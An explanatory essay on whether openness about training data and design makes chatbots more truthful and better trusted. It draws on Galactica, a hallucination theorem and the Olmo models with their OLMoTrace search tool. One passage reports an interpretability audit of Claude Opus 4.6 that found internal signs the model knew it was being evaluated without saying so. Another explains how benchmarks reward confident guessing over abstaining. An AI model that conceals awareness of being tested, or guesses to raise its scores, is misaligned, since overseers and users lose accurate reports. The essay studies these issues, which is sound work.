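# Whether openness about AI design and data makes chatbots truthful and trusted

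## The argument for openness and its three claims

Chatbots are computer programs that converse and answer questions in ordinary language. The best known, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which produce text by predicting what is likely to come next. People ask them about subjects such as medicine, law and politics, and some of the answers are false. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many writers have argued that nobody can rely on chatbots for the truth until their makers become more open. Openness, or transparency, means making public how a company built its chatbot and how the chatbot behaves. A company might publish the training data, the training method, the instructions, the test results or the sources behind an answer. Such openness does not as obviously make chatbots more truthful or lead people to trust them for good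 reasons, and writers often argue for it without separating these ideas.

### How developers build a chatbot and what they can publish

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, describes the stages in which developers build a model. They first collect and clean a huge body of text, much of it from the web. In pretraining, they feed this text to a neural network, a set of simple processing units in connected layers, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network predicts wrongly. These strengths, called weights, are billions of numbers that together make up everything the model has learned. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on examples of the behaviour they want and rewarding it for outputs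 that people prefer or, in subjects such as mathematics, that a checker can confirm.

A chatbot is more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Whoever runs the system can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. When the system searches the web, it adds the text of the pages it finds to the model's input, a step called retrieval, so the answer can draw on those pages as well as on the model's weights. A false answer may therefore start with an error in the training data, a reward for confident guessing, a slanted instruction or a bad web page, and a company can be open about any one of these without disclosing the others.

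| Stage | What the developer or operator can publish | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The text, or a list of its sources and their proportions; the filtering code | Which sources dominate, and whether test questions were among them |
| Post-training | The example answers, the guidelines for raters, the reward method | Which kinds of answer the developer encouraged |
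| Finished model | The weights; test results | How the model behaves when they run and probe it themselves |
| System prompt | The wording | Any standing instruction on a disputed subject |
| Retrieval | Links to the pages behind an answer | Whether those pages support the answer |

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) sorts models by whether the developer releases the weights, the data and the "pipeline", meaning the training code and its documentation. OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Claude and Gemini 3 are fully closed. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek V4 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but whose data and pipeline stay private. Fully open models, with all three released, include Olmo, from the American nonprofit institute Ai2, and the Swiss model Apertus. The paper also counts a model as fully open if its developer publishes a large share of the data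 rather than all of it. The label covers only the model, so a company could put a fully open model behind a secret system prompt.

### Truthful and honest

"Truthful" and "honest" are near-synonyms in everyday speech, but they come apart for machines. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call a system truthful if what it states is true of the world, and honest if what it states matches what it believes. In their notation, for every statement S:

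- Truthful: states(S) ⟹ is_true(S)
- Honest: states(S) ⟹ believes(S)

An honest system with mistaken beliefs will sincerely repeat its mistakes. Evans and colleagues mention that GPT-3, a model from 2020, would repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard because an evaluator can check a statement against the facts without first deciding what it means for a program to believe something. They also see a loophole in the honesty standard. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for stating some useful falsehood, the system can do both by coming to believe the falsehood.

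Perfect truthfulness is out of reach, so the practical measure is how often a system makes false statements on questions that resemble real use. This measure has to count hallucinations, the plausible false statements that language models produce. It also has to account for abstaining, or answering "I don't know" instead of guessing, because a system that states nothing meets both definitions perfectly but is useless. Evans and colleagues estimate that testing a system that errs on one input in a thousand requires at least several thousand inputs. Such a test is large, but it does not require examining the training data or the weights.

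### The argument in its advocates' words

Bailey and Schneider (2023), in *AI Shouldn’t Decide What’s True*, were responding to Elon Musk's plan for a "TruthGPT". Mark Bailey teaches at the US National Intelligence University, and Susan Schneider is a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University. They start from Plato's account of knowledge as justified true belief and add that a solid justification needs a transparent process behind it. A search engine gives readers a list of websites to evaluate, but the chatbots of early 2023 returned a few paragraphs without sources. They also argue that a model's predictions stay within what it learned from its training text, so biased text produces biased answers, whether the bias comes from a programmer who mistakes an unrepresentative sample for the truth or from a government that wants propaganda. Finally, they argue that nobody can find the reason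 for an answer by inspecting the model itself: "One can't infer a rationale from a set of billions of numbers."

The last point fits poorly with the demand for openness. Publishing a model's weights releases billions of numbers but makes the rationale for an answer no easier to find in them. Bailey and Schneider want an explanation of why the model gave a particular answer, which is a scientific problem more than a matter of disclosure. That problem has become somewhat less hopeless since they wrote. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe in words the numbers that another model computes internally, and a further model to rebuild the numbers from the description. If the rebuilt numbers come close to the originals, the description must have carried real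 information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model's internal numbers indicated that it was being evaluated, though its output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their case studies by other means. There is still no full account of a model's workings, and Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from that goal and towards safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. The Claude audit also shows that a company can examine the inside of its own model while keeping the weights private.

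The point about biased data is stronger, but it does not by itself support openness, because it shows only that good data matter. A company can filter its data in private, and the methods that Evans and colleagues suggest for making systems more truthful (filtering the training text, retrieving facts from trusted sources, training on human judgments) all work without publication. Openness improves the answers only if outsiders find faults that the company missed or chose to ignore, and the company then corrects them. This is plausible, but it depends on how people and firms behave, so the claim needs evidence.

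The remaining premise, that justification requires a transparent process, is philosophical, and many philosophers would reject it. Process reliabilism, a view associated with Alvin Goldman, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands that process. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this view to computer simulations, and Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends it to algorithms in general, including machine learning. On this view, a researcher can be justified in believing a reliable algorithm's output without tracing its steps. If Durán is right, an opaque chatbot could in principle give its users justified beliefs.

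Durán does not think a high test score is enough, however. He gives the example of a program that two computer scientists built in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals, with a measured accuracy of about 95%. He denies that this figure justified anyone in believing that a given person was a criminal, or that inspecting the program's inner functions would have helped. Reliability in his sense also depends on sound methods of design and maintenance, expert knowledge and the scrutiny of a research community. Much of this concerns how the makers worked, which outsiders usually learn only if the makers tell them. Durán's account therefore undercuts the demand to see inside the model, but it is largely compatible with the demand to see how a company built and tested it.

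Other versions of the argument are less philosophical. Google, Microsoft and Baidu announced chatbots for web search in February 2023. That month, in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Coming to Search Engines. Can You Trust Them?*, Aleksandra Urman, a computational social scientist at the University of Zurich, objected that it was "completely untransparent" how such search would work, with serious consequences if the model hallucinated or spread misinformation. The article added that people rarely know what data a model learned from, whether an encyclopaedia or a gossip blog. The complaint still largely applies. Even among 41 releases with public weights, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) found only three that met its standard for reporting the subject domains of the pretraining text.

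The most direct recent statement comes from Ai2, which has a stake in the answer because it builds fully open models. Under the heading "Trust requires open evidence", Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that researchers need the data, code, evaluations and training process to reproduce results and assess claims about safety and reliability. It says trust comes from letting independent researchers examine the evidence instead of taking the developer's word. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, argued in June 2024 that releasing the full training data was essential for researchers to evaluate a model's accuracy, according to Axios' *Allen Institute CEO* (2024). Both statements concern what researchers can check, not whether an open model gives truer answers or whether ordinary users would trust it more. Ai2's Hanna Hajishirzi went further in 2025, telling GeekWire that transparency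 was essential to public trust.

### Three claims, and what would count as evidence

The argument contains at least three separate claims:

- **The accuracy claim:** openness makes a chatbot's answers more often true.
- **The evidence claim:** openness lets outsiders judge how often the answers are true.
- **The trust claim:** openness leads people to trust a chatbot as far as it deserves.

Each of the three claims could hold without the others. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance that the US standards agency NIST is now revising, touches on all three. It says that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, that an opaque system is difficult to assess, and that transparency increases confidence by promoting understanding. The first point limits the accuracy claim, and the second supports the evidence claim. The third falls short of the trust claim because confidence can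 rise in a system that does not merit it, whereas the trust claim is about calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how often the source is right.

The strength of each claim also matters. "Trust requires open evidence" makes open evidence a necessary condition for well-founded trust, not a sufficient one. A fully open chatbot that gives many false answers would therefore not refute Ai2's position, though it would refute the claim that openness guarantees truth. Refuting Ai2's position would take a closed chatbot that people trust, with good reason, on other grounds. Evans and colleagues argue that neither transparency, by which they mean an understanding of a system's inner mechanisms, nor truthfulness entails the other. A transparent system could still say many false things, and a truthful one could remain opaque. A weaker and perhaps more sensible position is that openness is neither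 necessary nor sufficient but tends to help. Testing that position requires comparing open and closed chatbots, because single counterexamples cannot refute a claim about a tendency.

One way to test the accuracy claim is to compare the error rates of more and less open chatbots. But companies that publish little may also have more money and computing power, and their models may make fewer errors for that reason. A better test would follow one chatbot over time and look for cases in which a disclosure exposed a fault, the developer corrected it, and false answers became less frequent. If disclosures increase and the error rate does not change, that counts against the claim.

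Anyone can ask a closed chatbot a thousand questions and count the false answers, so the evidence claim depends on openness revealing something that such testing cannot. One candidate is test contamination, where test questions appear in the training data. Because the training data of Olmo 3 are public, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, could search them for test questions. In one post-training dataset, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle test on which Ai2 reports results. Ai2 has since fixed the error. The test covered puzzles rather than facts about the world, but the same search would work for a factual test, and no outsider can run it on the data behind a fully closed model.

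Zingg and colleagues, however, point out that users cannot currently confirm that the published data produced the published weights. Two training runs with the same data and code generally end in different weights, and very few organisations could afford a second run of a large model. Outsiders can retrain parts of a model as an approximate check, but for the rest they still rely on the developer's word, which openness was supposed to replace.

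Evidence on the trust claim has to come from studies of people. An experiment would support the claim if disclosure raised trust in accurate answers and lowered it in inaccurate ones. If disclosure raised trust in both, that would count against the claim. A high level of trust alone is weak evidence either way. Urman told Scientific American that almost 80% of the people in a survey, unpublished at the time, considered the summaries and extracts in Google's search results accurate. Without knowing how many of those summaries were accurate, nobody can tell whether that is too much trust or too little. Hardly any users will search a training corpus themselves, so what outside researchers learn from one has to reach the public some other way before it can affect how much people trust the chatbot.

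## Galactica: a curated, documented corpus and false answers

Meta built Galactica, a language model for science, from text it had selected, and documented the selection. It launched a public demo on 15 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and withdrew it on 17 November after scientists posted examples of false but fluent answers. The case bears mainly on the claim that openness makes chatbots more accurate. Advocates of openness hope that disclosure will push companies towards better data, but Meta had already chosen Galactica's data with unusual care and published a description of its choices.

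### What Meta built and what it disclosed

Most language models learn from loosely selected web text. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, considered this a poor basis for science because a model may reproduce the misinformation in its corpus. They noted that social media conversations made up half the corpus of Google's PaLM model. They wanted to know whether a model would work if people chose its training text. Their corpus held 106 billion tokens (words and word fragments), compared with at least 300 billion for GPT-3 and PaLM. About 48 million scientific papers and abstracts made up 83% of their corpus. Computer code made up 7%, reference works such as Wikipedia and open textbooks 6.5%, databases of proteins, chemical compounds and the like 2%, and general web pages only 1%.

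The team filtered the corpus strictly. It trained a classifier to find scientific websites, then picked about 200 of them by hand. From Semantic Scholar, a large index of papers, it dropped journals whose papers averaged less than one citation each by the team's rough count. It also left out whole fields over doubts about quality, including psychology, economics, history and philosophy. These rules select for academic standing rather than truth. No team could check the claims in 48 million papers. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* also pointed out that published research already leans towards positive results and certainty.

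The paper gives the number of documents and tokens from each source, the filters and the training settings. To check for test contamination, the team removed every question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. The paper reports that most scores hardly changed. Meta also published the weights in five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters, according to AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*. But the paper did not announce a release of the corpus. Galactica was therefore an open-weight model whose training data outsiders could read about in detail but not search.

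On scientific tests the results were good for 2022.

| Test | Largest Galactica model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling 434 named equations | 68.2% | GPT-3: 49.0% |
| MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 20.4% | PaLM: 8.8% |
| PubMedQA, questions on biomedical research | 77.6% | Previous best: 72.2% |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | 26% | OPT, a general-purpose model: 21% |

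In the last row, the most relevant here, Galactica beat the other models the team tested on TruthfulQA but chose the true answer to only about a quarter of the 817 questions. Taylor and colleagues concluded that bad data alone could not explain why language models do poorly on this test, since their corpus was curated. They also could not say how much of Galactica's lead on other tests came from the corpus, because they had mixed practice questions and answers into the training text, including some from PubMedQA, and did not measure the two effects separately.

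An appendix contained a clearer warning. Galactica could suggest a reference for a passage of text, and the team compared two ways of training it to do this. In one version the model wrote out a paper's title, and in the other it produced a code. The test used a mid-sized model and 1,705 machine-learning methods. For each method the model had to name the paper that introduced it, and the team sorted the results by how often the dataset cited that paper. These are the figures for titles:

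| Citations of the right paper | Correct | Hallucinated | Otherwise wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 31.7% |
| 10 to 24 | 43.0% | 15.8% | 41.2% |
| 100 to 499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 27.1% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% |

Identifying papers by code instead of title nearly eliminated hallucinated references, but most answers were still wrong. For papers with one citation, hallucinations fell to 3.5% of answers and correct answers fell to 1.8%, while the other 94.7% were wrong in some other way. The team chose titles because they produced correct answers more often, but noted that they also led to more hallucination in the smaller models.

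### Three days online

Users of the demo soon found that Galactica credited real authors with papers that do not exist, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. Michael Black, the director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it on several subjects and wrote that the output "was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Gizmodo described a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. The researchers who wrote for The Conversation asked about their own fields and got the right buzzwords but the wrong details, such as the features of one algorithm attributed to a related one. They argued that the tool is useless for explaining things if only an expert can tell that an explanation is wrong.

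Critics picked out these examples, so they show that Galactica produced such falsehoods but not how often. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, said a year later that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). The article gives no figures.

Meta had disclosed the weakness. The demo carried four disclaimers about hallucinations, and a spokesperson said that Galactica "is not a source of truth", as Gizmodo reported. Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, later explained the team's thinking in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted on his weblog. In the name of openness, the team had wanted to share the base model, which had gone through pretraining but not post-training, "warts and all", so that people could see what it could do. "Obviously this didn't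 work," Taylor added. He also admitted that the eight-person team was overstretched and had released the demo without checks.

The aftermath of Galactica gives little support to the idea that candour earns trust. ChatGPT had the same fault, which OpenAI also acknowledged at launch, and OpenAI kept its weights private. VentureBeat reported that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users a year later. This comparison proves little, because popularity doesn't measure trust and the two products differed in other ways. There is clearer evidence that public criticism of Galactica's open release made Meta more guarded, at least for a while. When Meta released its next model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave Galactica's reception as the reason.

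### From writing statements to judging them

A model trained on selected papers may still cite papers that don't exist. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. The paper proves that a model which fits its corpus well will still produce falsehoods on some subjects, even if the corpus, unlike Galactica's, contains no errors.

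Their proof compares writing with judging. A model that writes only true statements must in effect avoid all the plausible false ones, so writing without error is at least as hard as telling true statements from false. Where the data do not allow anyone to tell them apart, errors in writing follow. The steps are these:

1. Take all plausible statements and divide them into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. The symbols |V| and |E| stand for how many there are of each.
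2. The model produces each statement x with some probability, p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability of all the statements in E.
3. Set a judging test in which half the statements come from the training text, and are therefore valid, and half come at random from E.
4. Use the model as the judge. If p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, count x as judged valid, and otherwise as judged false. (A model that produced nothing but errors, each equally often, would give every one of them a probability of exactly 1/|E|.)
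5. Call the share of wrong verdicts err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid".

The result is a lower limit on the error rate:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text. It is the difference between the shares of the model's output and of the training text that lie above the threshold. A small δ is a weak form of calibration.

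The inequality comes from adding two limits. Every false statement that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the fraction of E that the judge accepts is no larger than the probability that the model produces one of those statements. The judge also wrongly rejects some share of the training text, and the same share of the model's output, give or take δ, must lie below the threshold. Valid statements make up at most |V|/|E| of that output, since there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest consists of errors. The factor of 2 appears because the error rate on each half of the test has a weight of one half in err_iiv.

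Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training favors such improvements. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than valid ones. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the true date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.5%. If the judge got 15% of such statements wrong and δ were zero, the model would give false birthdays at least 29% of the time.

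### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely misspell words because they can learn spelling patterns from examples, but birthdays follow no pattern that would let a model infer them from other facts about a person. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues use the inequality to predict a minimum error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

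The reasoning uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. In a sample from a large population, the share of items that appear only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. If users ask about people in the same proportions, roughly 20% of their questions will concern someone whose birthday is missing from the corpus. The model has no basis for choosing among 365 dates, so a guess will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The argument predicts errors on these missing birthdays. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how often such questions will come up, and the model may have memorised all of them.

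The exact theorem subtracts a few terms from this figure. With sr for the share of training examples that state a once-seen fact, N for the number of training examples and |E| for the number of wrong answers to each question, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million examples and δ at zero, a once-seen share of 20% implies an error rate of at least about 18%. With one million examples, the minimum is only about 8%, so rounding it to 20% is suitable for very large corpora. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum, so the bound is not overly pessimistic for facts of this kind.

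A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". But a calibrated base model gives that answer about as often as it appears in the training text, and writers of obituaries and encyclopaedia entries seldom state that they do not know a date. If a model abstains much more often than that, δ becomes large and the inequality no longer guarantees any errors.

Adam Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for his birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew the date. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

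Galactica's citation results fit this account, although Taylor and colleagues produced them three years earlier and for another purpose. Hallucinated references were most common where the model had the fewest examples to learn from, and disappeared for the most cited methods papers. The fit is loose because a paper's subject gives some clue to its title, while a birthday has to be known outright, and because the table covers papers that the data did mention. The results are suggestive but do not test the theorem.

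Kalai and colleagues list false statements in the training text as a separate cause of error, so cleaning a corpus can remove some falsehoods. The theorem describes the errors that would remain even with a perfect corpus. They also list weaknesses of the model itself as a cause. Asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek's R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and arrived at 1, an improvement that required no change to the corpus.

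### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have a reason not to teach this thoroughly, because the tests they compete on give little or no credit for abstaining. The researchers examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no points for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

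In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models can each answer 70 correctly. On the other 30, one model abstains and the other guesses. The guesses are right one time in five, so the second model gets 6 more right and 24 wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score at −1 per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Guessing model | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 52 |

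Under the usual scoring, the model that made 24 false statements ranks above the one that made none. A wrong guess loses no points, so guessing can only raise a model's score, however small the chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence level, t, above which the model should answer. The model would lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, earn 1 for a right one, and score 0 for abstaining. If its chance of being right is c, its average score for answering is c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, as in the table, and 9 points at t = 0.9. They want these rules added to the main tests that developers already use, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside many others that reward guessing.

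This part of the paper is less secure than the theorem. It shows how the tests are scored and what a model that maximised its score would do, but it includes no experiment that trains the same model under both rules. A company can also penalise false answers in its own training, whatever the public tests reward. Still, the argument exposes a weakness in one common form of openness, because a company that publishes only the percentage of correct answers gives the public a figure that guessing improves. Publishing wrong answers and abstentions separately would let readers see the difference between the two models above.

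### How far the theory reaches

The lower limit applies to base models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The limit does not apply to this system because it is badly calibrated. Post-training can also worsen a chatbot's calibration, and data for GPT-4 show that it was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

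Web search is another way to avoid these errors, because a system can look up a birthday it has not learned. But a model that has learned to guess will still guess when the search finds nothing conclusive, and search does not help with counting letters. The theory also treats all errors as equally serious and leaves out ambiguous questions. Galactica, which went online as a base model, is closer to the case the theorem describes than today's chatbots are.

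Later work suggests that missing knowledge is only one cause of false answers. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested models on facts that the models could often supply when asked directly. For each question, they wrote a paragraph that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled one of them out. In one example, the model has to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein after reading about a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. It may still answer "Einstein", because its training text links him so strongly with relativity.

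With web search switched off, eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models gave the wrong name between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time over 2,925 questions. In many of these cases, the same model had answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly, which suggests that models don't err only when they lack the facts. The questions were designed as traps, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

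Hu and colleagues explain the errors as cases where an association that is common in the training text overrides a rarer one that the question requires. To keep the analysis manageable, their mathematical version makes the strong assumption that the rest of the question does not change the relative weight of the two candidates. They accept that a model trained on many examples of the two cues together may avoid the error. Their experiment does not test the theorem about facts that appear only once in the training data. That theorem concerns what a base model has had no chance to learn. Both explanations can be right, and in both, the frequency of facts in the training data matters.

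### What publishing the corpus could have changed

If Meta had published all 106 billion tokens along with the weights, Galactica's answers would have been the same. Outsiders might have found faulty papers or neglected subjects, and Meta might have corrected them in a later version. Those corrections could have reduced errors that came from the text, but they would have helped much less with facts missing from it, because adding one person's birthday doesn't supply anyone else's. Teaching the model to abstain, or connecting it to a search engine, would have dealt with many such gaps at once, and Meta could have done either without publishing anything.

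Critics also did not need the corpus to expose the invented papers, because they could use the demo and look for the references themselves. In this case, then, access to the model mattered most for the evidence claim.

If the corpus had been public, it could have shown users where to expect errors. The citation table in Galactica's appendix does this on a small scale, but only people with access to the data could make it. A chemist could have counted how often particular reactions appear in the text and been more suspicious of answers about the rare ones. Researchers could also have compared the share of facts that appear only once with the model's error rate, which would test the theorem of Kalai and colleagues on a working model. Checking Hu and colleagues' explanation would require the same kind of count, which outsiders cannot make because the training data for the models in that experiment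 are private.

A searchable corpus would also have helped to explain individual falsehoods. For example, a search could have shown whether a paper recommending crushed glass was among the 48 million and had passed the filters. If none had turned up, that would have meant the model generated the study itself, which stricter filters would not have prevented.

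## Olmo: a chatbot whose training data anyone can search

Meta described Galactica's training text but did not release it. Ai2, which argues that trust requires open evidence, publishes the training text of its Olmo models and has built a search tool, OLMoTrace, that compares a model's answer with that text in seconds. Olmo is therefore the strongest test of what openness can do. It is relevant to the accuracy claim because searching the data might lead to corrections. It is even more relevant to the evidence claim because outsiders can study Olmo in ways they can't study a closed model.

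### What Ai2 publishes

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the release, which includes about 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text, another 100 billion tokens meant to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and up to 100 billion more that teach the model to handle long documents. Ai2 also published the post-training examples, the code for filtering and training, the training logs, the tests, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. It also released the pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens from which it drew the final pretraining mix, so outsiders can see some of what it left out. Some other developers publish only a list of web addresses, and Zingg and colleagues point out that those pages can change or disappear.

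The flagship version, Olmo 3.1 Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ettinger and colleagues compared it with open-weight models of similar size, including Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 3, and with Ai2's previous model.

| Test (score in %) | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Olmo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, mathematics problems | 96.2 | 95.4 | 87.4 | 49.2 |
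| MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 86.4 | 88.8 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 57.5 | 67.3 | 45.0 | 36.4 |
| PopQA, short factual questions, many on obscure subjects | 30.9 | 30.7 | 30.2 | 37.2 |

Ai2 ran these tests itself, but anyone can repeat them because the weights and test code are public. Olmo 3.1 came close to Qwen 3 after training on about a sixth as many tokens, so full openness did not stop Ai2 from building a competitive model of this size. All four models date from 2025 or earlier. Ai2's newest fully open models, announced in *Introducing Olmicro* in November 2026, are much smaller research models with at most 2.7 billion weights.

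Of the four tests, PopQA is the most relevant to truthfulness, and the models' scores on it hardly differ. The two highest scores among all ten models belonged to fully open ones, Olmo 2 and the Swiss model Apertus (33.6%), which did poorly on most of the other tests. This is no reason to think openness caused the higher scores, because Olmo 3 is as open as Olmo 2 and did worse. The scores count only correct answers, so they are also a poor guide to how often Olmo hallucinates.

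Openness may even reduce accuracy somewhat. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which high-quality proprietary text improved models, but the owners of such text seldom let developers publish it. A developer who promises to release everything has to do without it. Some developers release most of their data and keep the proprietary part private.

Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* (2026) reports that Nextcloud, an open-source collaboration platform whose users include Germany's federal government, chose Olmo 3 because it is fully open and customers can run it on their own machines. But an ethics rating from a company that itself makes open software is weak evidence that the public trusts Olmo's answers or should trust them.

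### How OLMoTrace finds a match

*OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the search tool as it worked with Olmo 2, whose largest version learned from 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. In one example, Olmo wrote, "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace highlighted the phrase and displayed training documents that contained it word for word. For most pretraining documents, the user can also follow a link to the original web page.

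The tool starts work once the model has finished its answer, and goes through five steps:

1. Find every span, or run of words, in the answer that also appears word for word in the training text. A span may not continue past a full stop or a line break, and the tool drops any span that lies inside a longer match.
2. Keep the most distinctive spans. Their number is 5% of the answer's length in tokens, so an answer of 458 tokens keeps 23.
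3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping spans into one highlight, and passages from the same document into one entry.
5. Rank the documents by how well they fit the user's question and the model's answer, and show the most relevant in the strongest colour.

The first step is the hardest because an answer of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 possible spans, and checking each against trillions of tokens would take far too long. Liu and colleagues therefore prepare an index in advance. It lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find the longest match that begins at "space", the tool looks up where the answer from that word on would fall in the sorted list. The longest match is always at the entry just before or just after that place. The tool needs only one lookup for each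 token in the answer, and each lookup takes about 40 comparisons because every comparison halves the part of the list still to search. In a trial on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average.

The second step needs a measure of distinctiveness. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training text:

P(span) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token n)

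If three tokens make up 5%, 1% and 0.1% of the text, the product of their frequencies is 0.0000005. Adding a fourth token with a frequency of 0.01% makes the product ten thousand times smaller. Spans with a low product are therefore long or contain rare words. The team first kept the longest spans. When it switched to keeping those with the lowest product, the share of top-ranked documents that were relevant rose from 57.1% to 64.3%.

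The tool does its final ranking with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that favours documents sharing words with the query, especially rare words. Liu and colleagues checked the results on a scale from 0, for a document on a different topic, to 3, for a direct match in topic and scope. A human expert rated results from an early version. The team then used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, after finding that its ratings mostly agreed with the expert's. In the final version, the first-ranked document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. A score of 2 or 3 counted as relevant, and 63.3% of first-ranked documents and 55.1% of the top five scored that high. These figures may be slightly too high, because the team used the same judge to help choose the tool's settings. Even so, more than a third of first-ranked documents were not clearly about the subject of the answer.

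### What a match means

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the answer, or as evidence or a citation for it. The model may have learned the date of the Space Needle from hundreds of other pages that worded it differently. Methods called influence functions estimate how much a particular training example affected an answer, but they require too much computation to run over trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace relies on the rougher assumption that a document that shares the answer's wording probably influenced it. Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

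People can easily read too much into a match between a chatbot's answer and its training text, as a GeekWire article shows. Anthropic had studied how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59, and traced the answer to complex processes inside the model. Ai2 then found the same sum, with its answer, several times in Olmo's training text, and GeekWire concluded that a model might simply be repeating an answer it has seen. Olmo may be doing that, but the match does not prove it. The match is weaker evidence about Claude, because Claude's training text is private and Anthropic had examined the model's internal workings directly.

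A match is also poor evidence that a statement is true, since the training text includes errors. Jiacheng Liu told GeekWire that Ai2 had traced some false claims to documents that "just contain wrong things". In such cases, OLMoTrace would show a source that matches the false answer. Liu and colleagues advise users to read the document in context and consider whether the website is reliable, which search engine users also have to do.

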